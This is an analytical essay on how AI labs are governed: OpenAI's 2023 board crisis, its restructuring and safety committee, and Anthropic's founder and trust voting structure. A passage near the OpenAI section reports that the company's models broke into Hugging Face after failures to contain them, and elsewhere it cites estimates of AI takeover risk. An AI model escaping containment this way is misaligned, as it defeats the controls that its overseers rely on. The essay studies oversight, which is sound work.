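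The four witnesses aren't independent sources, because much of what Sutskever believed came from Murati. All four also had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley lost their seats over the affair, and Murati and Sutskever have since founded rival companies. But Sutskever also had good reason to go easy on Altman, and he didn't. He still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Toner, McCauley and Murati also described their own dealings with Altman. He probably did keep his directors poorly informed, though it's less clear how often he deceived them.

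Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He attributed his dismissal to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also doubted that the directors had fired him solely for a lack of candor.

The testimony helps show why a loss of trust and concerns about safety, which WilmerHale's lawyers separated, are hard to keep apart at an AI lab. Directors who don't build the models learn about safety reviews mainly from the people who do, and if they can't believe the chief executive about those reviews, they can't oversee safety. McCauley worried about this at a time when she thought "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". The directors may have thought they were protecting the mission even if they had no particular product in mind.

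### "Double trouble"

Fried and Reiter draw the broadest lesson from the affair. They argue that boards like OpenAI's may do too much, though they accept critics' usual concern that such boards can be captured and do too little. No bonus scheme can reward directors for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that, and investors can't replace directors who choose their own successors. So neither pay nor the threat of removal stops these directors from hurting investors or defeating the board's own purpose. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when directors do both at once.

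Proponents of executive discretion argue that OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the value of investors' stakes and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman returned, and most of the directors left. The researchers with the strongest reputations for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left too and started competitors.

Their other case is Ben & Jerry's, where the independent directors who guarded the brand's social mission held nine of the eleven board seats. They could also block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff answered.

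The directors and Unilever kept their quarrels private for two decades, and the directors seem to have won some. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open.

The public breakdown came over Israel. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's directors told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving the country. A year later, when the directors announced that they wouldn't renew the Israeli licensee's contract, the chief executive, who controlled the company's website, added a sentence promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors protested to NBC News that this wasn't their position.

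In June 2022, Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving a Ben & Jerry's licensee permanent rights, including the brand's Hebrew name. Ben & Jerry's directors sued, and by the end of the year Unilever had promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative and give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever was blocking the donations and censoring their posts about Israel. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues, and the other independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Only two directors remained, both appointed by the company. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

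### From ice cream to AI

In both stories, directors whom investors couldn't dismiss made a dramatic announcement that backfired. But the evidence for each half of "double trouble" is weaker than Fried and Reiter suggest in their summary.

Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value soon after the boycott announcement, but the company had just released disappointing results, and the headline Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, but the headline they cite for that mentions a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK. American states' sales of Unilever securities are easier to connect to the boycott, but New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever shares, less than a tenth of 1% of the company's market value. The directors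 plainly cost Unilever money and caused it a great deal of trouble, but this evidence doesn't show how many billions, if any, were lost because of them. OpenAI's investors had a terrible weekend and then did extremely well. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion.

The harm to the mission is clear enough at Ben & Jerry's, but at OpenAI it depends on why people left. Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and Murati had wanted Altman back. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave better evidence. She testified that in 2024 the company broke up her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. She also worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than their predecessors. Her testimony supports Fried and Reiter, but she had watched OpenAI turn toward commercial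 products throughout her time there, so some of these changes would probably have happened anyway.

Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had motives other than safety, but argue that the damage was the same either way. They're right about the damage, but the motive still affects what lesson to draw, because a board chosen by investors can also stop trusting a chief executive's word. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, testified that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused either meltdown. They may be right about OpenAI, if only because such directors would have called Microsoft first. But the mistakes WilmerHale listed were procedural. The directors may have been careless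 because no one could dismiss them, but they could still have hired an investigator or called an investor.

Guardian arrangements broke down at two of the three companies, after about 21 years at Ben & Jerry's and about four at OpenAI. Two breakdowns in about 25 combined years of operation is a less damning record than two failures in three companies suggests. The danger is real, but nobody can estimate how often such arrangements fail. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they accept that some might work indefinitely.

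The lesson is also hard to apply to AI because the stakes are so different. Ben & Jerry's directors quarreled with Unilever over where to sell a harmless product, while a lab's directors might have to stop the release of a dangerous one. A board that blundered once a decade could still be worth having if it prevented a single catastrophe. Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, but add that one cautious lab achieves little if its rivals rush to sell whatever it gives up.

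Guardians also have a harder job at an AI lab than at an ice cream company. Most of a lab's value lies in people who can resign on Friday and start work for Microsoft on Monday, whereas an ice cream factory in Vermont stays with its owner. A lab's directors can therefore keep all their votes and still lose most of the company's value.

### An incompetent board or a powerless one

Many of the facts fit the view that OpenAI's directors were simply bad at their job. Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He hadn't expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". Nadella, who couldn't get clear reasons from the directors, called it "amateur city". The need to keep the plan from Altman may explain why they told nobody before Friday noon, but they still gave no examples after he knew, although they had a 52-page memo to draw on. Even Murati,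 who had supplied much of it, was asking them for a proper explanation.

Other facts suggest that the board had lost control long before that Friday. It had the legal right to oversee Altman but depended on him for information, and it learned about the company's most important product from social media. Sutskever had to wait at least a year for a board that would consider removing Altman. His fear of Altman also helps to explain the failure to investigate, since Altman would have heard about it if the board had interviewed a dozen executives about him. Altman's power therefore explains some of what looks like incompetence, but not all of it, because Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to check his stories.

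The 97% of staff who signed the letter included Murati and Sutskever, who both believed Altman had been dishonest, so the signatures don't measure confidence in him. Sutskever said he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and others presumably did so for the same reason. Once several hundred colleagues had threatened to leave, even an employee who distrusted Altman had a strong reason to join them, because equity in the company would be worthless if everyone left. A leader can therefore keep the job without being trusted if he is the one person whose return would stop employees from leaving.

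The directors might have won if they had prepared better. Had they hired outside lawyers in October to check the memo's main claims, and published three solid examples on the day of the dismissal, they might well have kept the support of Murati, who objected largely to the process, and perhaps Sutskever too. With the interim chief executive and the chief scientist on their side, they would have faced a smaller revolt, so it is hard to call them powerless. But Microsoft would still have wanted Altman and would still have had jobs to offer. A board with full legal authority shouldn't have needed to win a contest for support to remove its chief executive.

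The events of November 2023 support the case for executive discretion in one respect: they are good evidence that overseers can be incompetent and destabilizing. They are no evidence that leaders need more freedom to act fast, because there was no emergency and the directors chose the date themselves. Telling the directors about ChatGPT beforehand would not have slowed its launch either, since it would have taken only a five-minute email.

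Sutskever testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians. If he's right, the people who end up running labs will tend to be the ones best able to defeat a board, whether or not they have the best judgment about AI.

In 2023 OpenAI's investors lacked the kind of kill switch that Fried and Reiter favor and that Anthropic's investors have. With the staff's help, they still got three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman off the board within five days.

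## OpenAI's restructuring and the capture of boards

The deal that ended the November 2023 crisis replaced most of OpenAI's directors but did not change its legal structure. NTD reported that Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. None of the three had made a career in AI safety.

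That May the board set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as an early member, so the chief executive was helping to oversee himself. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. In September, after a 90-day review, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, with Kolter as chair. Jay Peters of The Verge named the other members as Seligman, D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; Altman was no longer on the committee. If the committee had safety concerns about a release, it could delay the release until the company had dealt with them.

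### The plan to end nonprofit control

Late in 2024 OpenAI proposed a bigger change, in which its business would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would stop overseeing it in return for a large stake. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had begun a review that October. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Bonta's authority came from his duty to supervise charitable assets held in California.

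OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials have an interest in taking credit, and others also campaigned against the plan, but the attorneys general had the legal power to obstruct it. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, after Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and Jennings declared that she had no objection. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the change, still thought the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called it "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

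OpenAI's directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, yet they were apparently willing to let the nonprofit give up control of the business. Two attorneys general, neither of whom owned shares in the company or worked there, helped prevent this. Because a charity's directors can be accountable to an attorney general, Fried and Reiter's description of mission guardians as people who answer to nobody needs qualifying. But this oversight is slow. Attorney General Jennings took more than a year, which is acceptable for a corporate restructuring but too long when a lab must decide within days whether to release a model.

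### What the foundation controls

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, according to Stokel-Walker. A stake of that size wouldn't normally bring control, but a special class of stock, Class N, gives the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to get the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create any other stock that votes on directors. Investors therefore can't use votes to gain board seats. The foundation's board could give up the Class N stock, but it must tell California at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control. Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco.

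The agreement requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not investors' returns, on questions of safety and security. It also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, in the foundation rather than the company.

These powers look weaker given who holds them. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the first ten months and found that every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman sits on both boards. If the foundation's board had to decide whether to overrule the company's board, nearly all its members would be judging a decision they had already made as company directors. The foundation's board can also change the committee's authority if it gives California advance notice.

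Kolter sits only on the foundation's board because both attorneys general made that a condition of the deal, evidently so that the person in charge of safety would have no responsibility for the company's commercial results. To keep him informed, the memorandum lets him attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors receive, along with any additional safety information shared with them, but he still depends on the company to tell its directors what they need to know.

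The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find another director who would serve only on the foundation's board. In July 2026 it instead appointed two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. In September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of Paul Christiano as a director. He is also a member of the safety committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

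From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became a senior adviser at the US government's center for testing AI models. He has kept that post but recuses himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. By November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A captured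 overseer would be unlikely to say this in public, but Christiano has one vote on the committee, and most of his fellow directors are also responsible for the company's business.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's written procedure is its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025. It covers models that might help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. A release goes through five steps.

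1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, mostly with automated tests, and write a report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability. High means that it could significantly worsen an existing threat of severe harm, and Critical that it could create a new kind of threat. The panel can ask for more tests.
3. If the model has reached either level, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The panel judges whether they reduce the risk enough and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections.
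4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

Only the last step is a structural check. The company's leadership appoints the panel's members and chair to one-year terms and can make decisions without them. The framework explicitly gives the panel no power to "filibuster". Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive also sets the rules unless the board intervenes. One existing rule lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided OpenAI announces that it is doing so and remains more protective than the rival.

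It isn't clear how much power the committee has in the fifth step. In the framework, the board can reverse a decision the chief executive has already made. The California memorandum provides for a stronger power, an "effective approval right" for the committee over the company's actions on safety and security. If a release needs the committee's approval, the company has to wait for its decision, whereas if the committee can only get a decision reversed, the release goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. That difference matters a lot for part-time directors with other jobs. OpenAI had to put the approval right in a contract and give California a copy, but it has not published the contract.

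The framework is also out of date. OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI was still preparing the new version of the framework, and Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring staff to document a training run's safety before continuing it, a practice the company was still working to codify.

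Much of the framework is also hard to enforce from outside. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with new laws in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) said the older document was still "the foundation" of its approach. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under California law for violating the newer document, which is narrower and, for example, mostly leaves out models that the company uses only internally. Where the older document goes further, outsiders have to rely on the chief executive and the committee to follow it.

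### Has the committee ever said no?

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that it had held up other models by asking for more information, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found no public details about when or why the committee used its powers. There is no public record of the committee halting a release over the chief executive's objection. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it presented the decision as its own choice, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

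Two formal requests are decent evidence that the committee isn't a complete rubber stamp. They also count against the argument from speed, since OpenAI waited at least twice and is still one of the leading labs. But the lack of pushback could mean either that executives respect the committee or that it asks only for delays they don't much mind, and Kolter's testimony fits both explanations. To learn whether the veto works, we would need a case in which the committee stopped a release that Altman wanted.

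A committee also needs enough information to know when to object. OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, after earlier failures to contain them. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about those failures before the break-in. There is also no public sign that the foundation employs people to help the committee oversee the company.

When the restructuring went through, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected a "pretty active role" for the committee, LAist reported. But at the 2026 trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd way for the foundation's own chair to divide the work, though he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to deny the foundation's oversight role.

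### Who captures a board

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, contains the best-developed argument that boards like OpenAI's will be captured. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their example, a company could make more money by polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers to buy all the shares at a high price. Many shareholders dislike pollution, but each owns too few shares to affect the result, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. The company's directors anticipate this and pollute first, which raises the share price and keeps the bidder away. Hart and Zingales call this gradual loss of a company's social purpose "amoral drift".

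A founder can resist drift by taking power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. *Amoral Drift* argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. An AI lab depends on a few technology giants for computing power and on researchers who are very hard to replace. It gives both groups a share of its future profits, which makes them what the chapter calls "superstakeholders". They don't need votes to push the board toward profit, because the company can't operate without them. The chapter's main example is from 2023, when Microsoft and OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated although neither could elect a director.

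The restructuring supports part of this argument. OpenAI's original plan would have freed the business from the nonprofit's control, much as the theory predicts. But Hart and Zingales blame drift partly on weak legal constraints, and the constraints on OpenAI were stronger than expected. The attorneys general made OpenAI keep the nonprofit in control, though they could do little about the company's dependence on its suppliers and staff.

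Investors, employees and executives capture a board by different means, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Investors ordinarily capture a board by electing its directors, which they can't do at OpenAI. They can still withhold money or computing power, and directors may have business ties that make them sympathetic to investors. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies.

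The foundation is also a very large investor. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation, a delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2.2 billion on paper, more than twice the $1 billion minimum it had set for its spending the following year. With that much at stake, even a director who sincerely wanted to pay for medical research could find reasons to think a model was safe enough. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

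Staff put pressure on the board by threatening to leave, and their shares give them a reason to want products released and the company's value to rise. *Amoral Drift* argues this persuasively but may treat employees too much as a single group. Some work on safety and would resign over a reckless release, which puts pressure on the board in the opposite direction. Their influence depends on how many colleagues would go with them. A lab could weaken the financial motive by paying safety staff in cash or by making everyone wait longer to sell shares, though it might then lose people to rivals that paid more generously.

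An executive can capture a board without owning much of the company, by influencing who joins it and controlling what it hears. *Amoral Drift* is less useful here because it focuses on people with equity. At OpenAI, Altman sat on the committee that was supposed to oversee his decisions. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. This is probably the episode in Sutskever's memo rather than a separate incident, but Murati was now giving her own account under oath. If a chief executive can mislead the chief technology officer about a safety review, a part-time director has little chance of noticing a similar deception.

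Executives also control the staff who prepare the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, as far as outsiders know, the company can reorganize that team without the committee's approval. The remedy would be to give the committee its own technical staff and let employees report to it directly.

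Protecting directors from investors does not make them independent of the chief executive, and may make them more dependent on him if he becomes their main source of information. Fried and Reiter's kill switch would let investors dismiss a reckless board, but they could also dismiss one that was right to stop a profitable release. *Amoral Drift* reviews evidence from companies owned by foundations, mostly in Europe, which suggests that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps to resist pressure for profit. That is a reason to want more directors like Kolter and Christiano, and fewer who sit on both boards.

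### What follows if a board is captured

If the pessimists are right and OpenAI's committee approves whatever the company wants, that is a reason to remove or repair the board, but it is not evidence that Altman's judgment is good or that he should decide alone. The screening model implies that a lab is better off without an overseer who always copies the chief executive. But removing that overseer does not correct the chief executive's own errors, and an independent replacement might catch some of them.

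The weakness of OpenAI's board may even be evidence against trusting the executive. If investors and staff can pressure a board that meets occasionally into giving way, they can presumably do the same to a chief executive who has to raise money from the investors and keep the staff from leaving. Altman owes his job to both groups. A particular leader might resist them better than the directors do, but we would need to see him turn down something profitable, since the directors' weakness isn't evidence of his strength. And if the executive himself captured the board, abolishing it would reward him.

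A reasonable argument for still abolishing a captured board is that legislators and attorneys general may leave OpenAI alone because they believe a committee is watching it, and might step in if they knew nobody was. This false comfort could be worse than the delay. But OpenAI could reduce it by publishing the committee's contract and a list of the releases the committee has delayed, with reasons, after removing anything dangerous. Abolition would also be hard to undo. The foundation can strengthen the committee by appointing one more person, as it did with Christiano, but two attorneys general took more than a year to secure the committee's current powers.

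## Anthropic's founder share and its trust

Anthropic splits the power to choose its directors between its founders and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI's company, by contrast, nearly everyone who could overrule the directors is also a director. Anthropic explained its arrangement in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, and went public on November 19. Buyers paid $83 a share, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The new shareholders have almost no say in how the company uses the money.

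### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Two carry a claim on the company's profits, and the other three exist only for their votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
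| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" only | No |

General votes cover almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues. The company warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

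Anthropic's seven founders together have 50.1% of the votes but own about a tenth of the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same share of the votes.

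*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the seven founders as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (president and chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann isn't among them, although Anthropic says "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026).

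### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders cast the Class F votes as a block, and a majority of those still in the group decides how. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes follow the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal, 60% of Class F votes do too.

Any four of the seven founders can now decide how the group votes. Power at Anthropic could become much more concentrated without anyone changing a document, because the number needed for a majority falls as founders leave. The share ends only once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, and if three were left, two of them could cast 50.1% of the vote. The Amodeis now need two colleagues to agree with them, but if they stayed and four of the others left, they would have a majority between them.

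Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies once adopted staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs several elections to replace the directors. Most large American companies have since moved to electing all directors every year.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Control would then pass from founders whom nobody can outvote to trustees who choose their own successors. Ordinary shareholders still couldn't elect most of the board, because the trust's share has no expiry date.

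### The trust's fourth director

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, having worked on it since the company began. It planned for the five trustees, who serve one-year terms, to elect a few directors at first and eventually most of the board. In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority.

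That majority lasted only until May, when another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust still hadn't replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops. His departure left the board with three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including both Amodeis. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

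In September, Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The trustees may have had good reasons for a slow search, but the vacancy meant they had only half the filled seats while the company decided how much power its founders would have.

The prospectus also attaches a condition to the trust's fourth seat on the seven-member board. The trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

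Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, ordinarily requires nominating committees to be independent, but it exempts companies that have a controlling shareholder. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, and has used it to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's power therefore lets a founder help veto the trust's choice of director.

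### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it also disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that these provisions might make the trust powerless, and that Anthropic had not shown that it could do anything its shareholders disliked.

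He then obtained the company's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each class of share. In *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), he wrote that finding nothing alarming in it was a small positive sign, but that his concerns remained. Changing the trust's section of the certificate required a set level of shareholder support and the approval of at least 75% of the board, or six directors on a full board of seven. If the trust had chosen four of the seven, at least three of its appointees would have had to agree.

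Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026. In the new version, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other share classes. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. This partly answers Stein-Perlman, since investors couldn't abolish the trust through the certificate alone. But the trust is hard to rely on as a check while the agreement that might cancel it is private, and loops urged Anthropic to publish it.

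The listing changed who would have to take part in overriding the trust. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can override it together, the employees presumably vote through their Class E shares, which, according to Popular AI, vote on specified protections. Neither group could then overrule the trust alone.

Outside investors have lost most of whatever power they had. They can never cast more than 49.9% of general votes, so they need the founders' support to win any override that depends on those votes. A 75% threshold, for example, would require the founders' share and about half of the Class A votes. An override that counted each class separately could work differently, but otherwise the founders now have a veto over the kill switch that Fried and Reiter wanted investors to have.

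The founders' share therefore protects the trust from investors but not from the founders. Stein-Perlman worried that shareholders would override the trust for profit. At the listed company, the greater danger to the trust is that the founders and staff will agree that the trustees are wrong.

In some ways employees are a sensible group to consult. They know the models much better than a part-time trustee does, and a formal vote would improve on the petition that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. In a secret ballot, an employee could oppose the chief executive without putting the company at risk. But employees also profit from releases, and they are used to working for the people who would ask for their votes.

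### A dispute over a release

Suppose Dario Amodei decides to release a model that the three directors elected solely by the trust think is too dangerous. The trustees agree with the directors, but Amodei won't wait. The trust can't block the release directly, because the prospectus gives it no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust's three directors could try to dismiss Amodei. Under the usual majority rule, they would need one more vote on the seven-member board. It could come from the seventh director, whose appointment needed the nominating committee's consent, or from one of the three directors the founders elect. But a founder-elected director who voted against Amodei might lose the seat at the next election, unless most of the founders also opposed him.

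If the seventh seat were empty, a three-to-three vote would leave Amodei in office. The nominating committee could therefore protect him by rejecting every candidate the trust proposed, a protection Altman did not have in 2023.

The trust could also replace the three directors it appoints, and the founders could not stop it with their general votes. That wouldn't help in this dispute, because those directors already agree with the trustees, but if they had sided with Amodei, the trust could appoint people more willing to oppose him. The founders can likewise replace the directors in three other seats if a majority of the founders agree. Replacing the seventh director requires both the trust and the nominating committee.

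If the trust found a fourth vote, Amodei would lose his post, and the founders' 50.1% would not be enough to reinstate him. They would need to persuade the board to reverse its decision or, if Mowshowitz is right, persuade employees to help them overrule the trust. A dismissal would probably last only if the seventh director supported it and enough of the staff tolerated it.

Changing the structure would be harder than replacing the chief executive. Stokel-Walker reports that it would take substantial agreement among several parties. The founders can defeat any change that needs a general vote, and under the September certificate nobody could convert the trust's share without the trust's consent. The trust and founders together have the best chance of changing the rules, but the founders and employees together may be able to do so over the trust's objection.

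The people best placed to remove Amodei are his co-founders. Four of them could replace the founder-elected directors and, together with the trust's three directors, control six board votes. This is an advantage of dividing control among seven people. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so no group of colleagues there could remove him.

This might not happen in time to stop the release. Amodei could order it in an afternoon, while the directors would need to learn about it, meet and find a fourth vote. The trust receives advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so that its directors can object. Letting the board's safety committee delay any release for a week would be a more direct remedy than threatening to dismiss the chief executive.

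### "Distinctly equipped"

Anthropic justifies the founders' voting power by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is plausible if the alternative is control by investors. People who buy a share for $83 mostly want it to be worth more later, and few of them will have thought hard about how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

The founders' share also guards against a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. At Anthropic, the founders could also vote down such a sale, which would block the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales worry about.

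But the trustees aren't investors, and they exist to protect the same mission. Even if the founders are better stewards than Wall Street, that doesn't justify giving them a say over the trust's fourth director. Anthropic would have to show that the founders are also better stewards than the trustees.

A defender could reply that trustees can make a terrible mistake, as OpenAI's board did in the way it dismissed Altman, and that letting founders and staff overrule them would give the company a way to recover. This is a fair argument, and requiring the employees' agreement makes it stronger. But the trust then offers little protection against a mistake that the founders and employees share. Shared mistakes seem quite likely at a company whose leaders expect AI to transform the world and whose staff joined because they agreed.

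Votes also can't protect Anthropic from the suppliers it depends on. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers financing for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google to $10 billion, down from $20 billion, according to Zinner.

### The general case for founder control

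*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, makes one of the best-known arguments for founders' supervoting shares, which economists and lawyers have debated for decades. A founder may have a plan that would make the company unusually valuable but whose merits outsiders can't yet see. Investors who control the company may lose patience and stop the plan halfway. A founder with secure control can finish it, and investors then share the gains in proportion to what they own.

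This argument fits safety work quite well. A lab might spend a year strengthening its defenses against theft. If the defenses work, investors will see the expense but no theft, and they may never be sure the money did any good. A founder who believes in the work can keep paying for it.

Outsiders can't tell a founder with a good plan from one with a bad plan. Goshen and Hamdani can reasonably say that investors accept this risk when they buy shares, and can pay less if they don't trust the founder. Someone who might be harmed by a badly tested model has not agreed to the risk and gets no discount for bearing it. The argument is therefore stronger for protecting founders from investors than for protecting them from overseers who represent the public.

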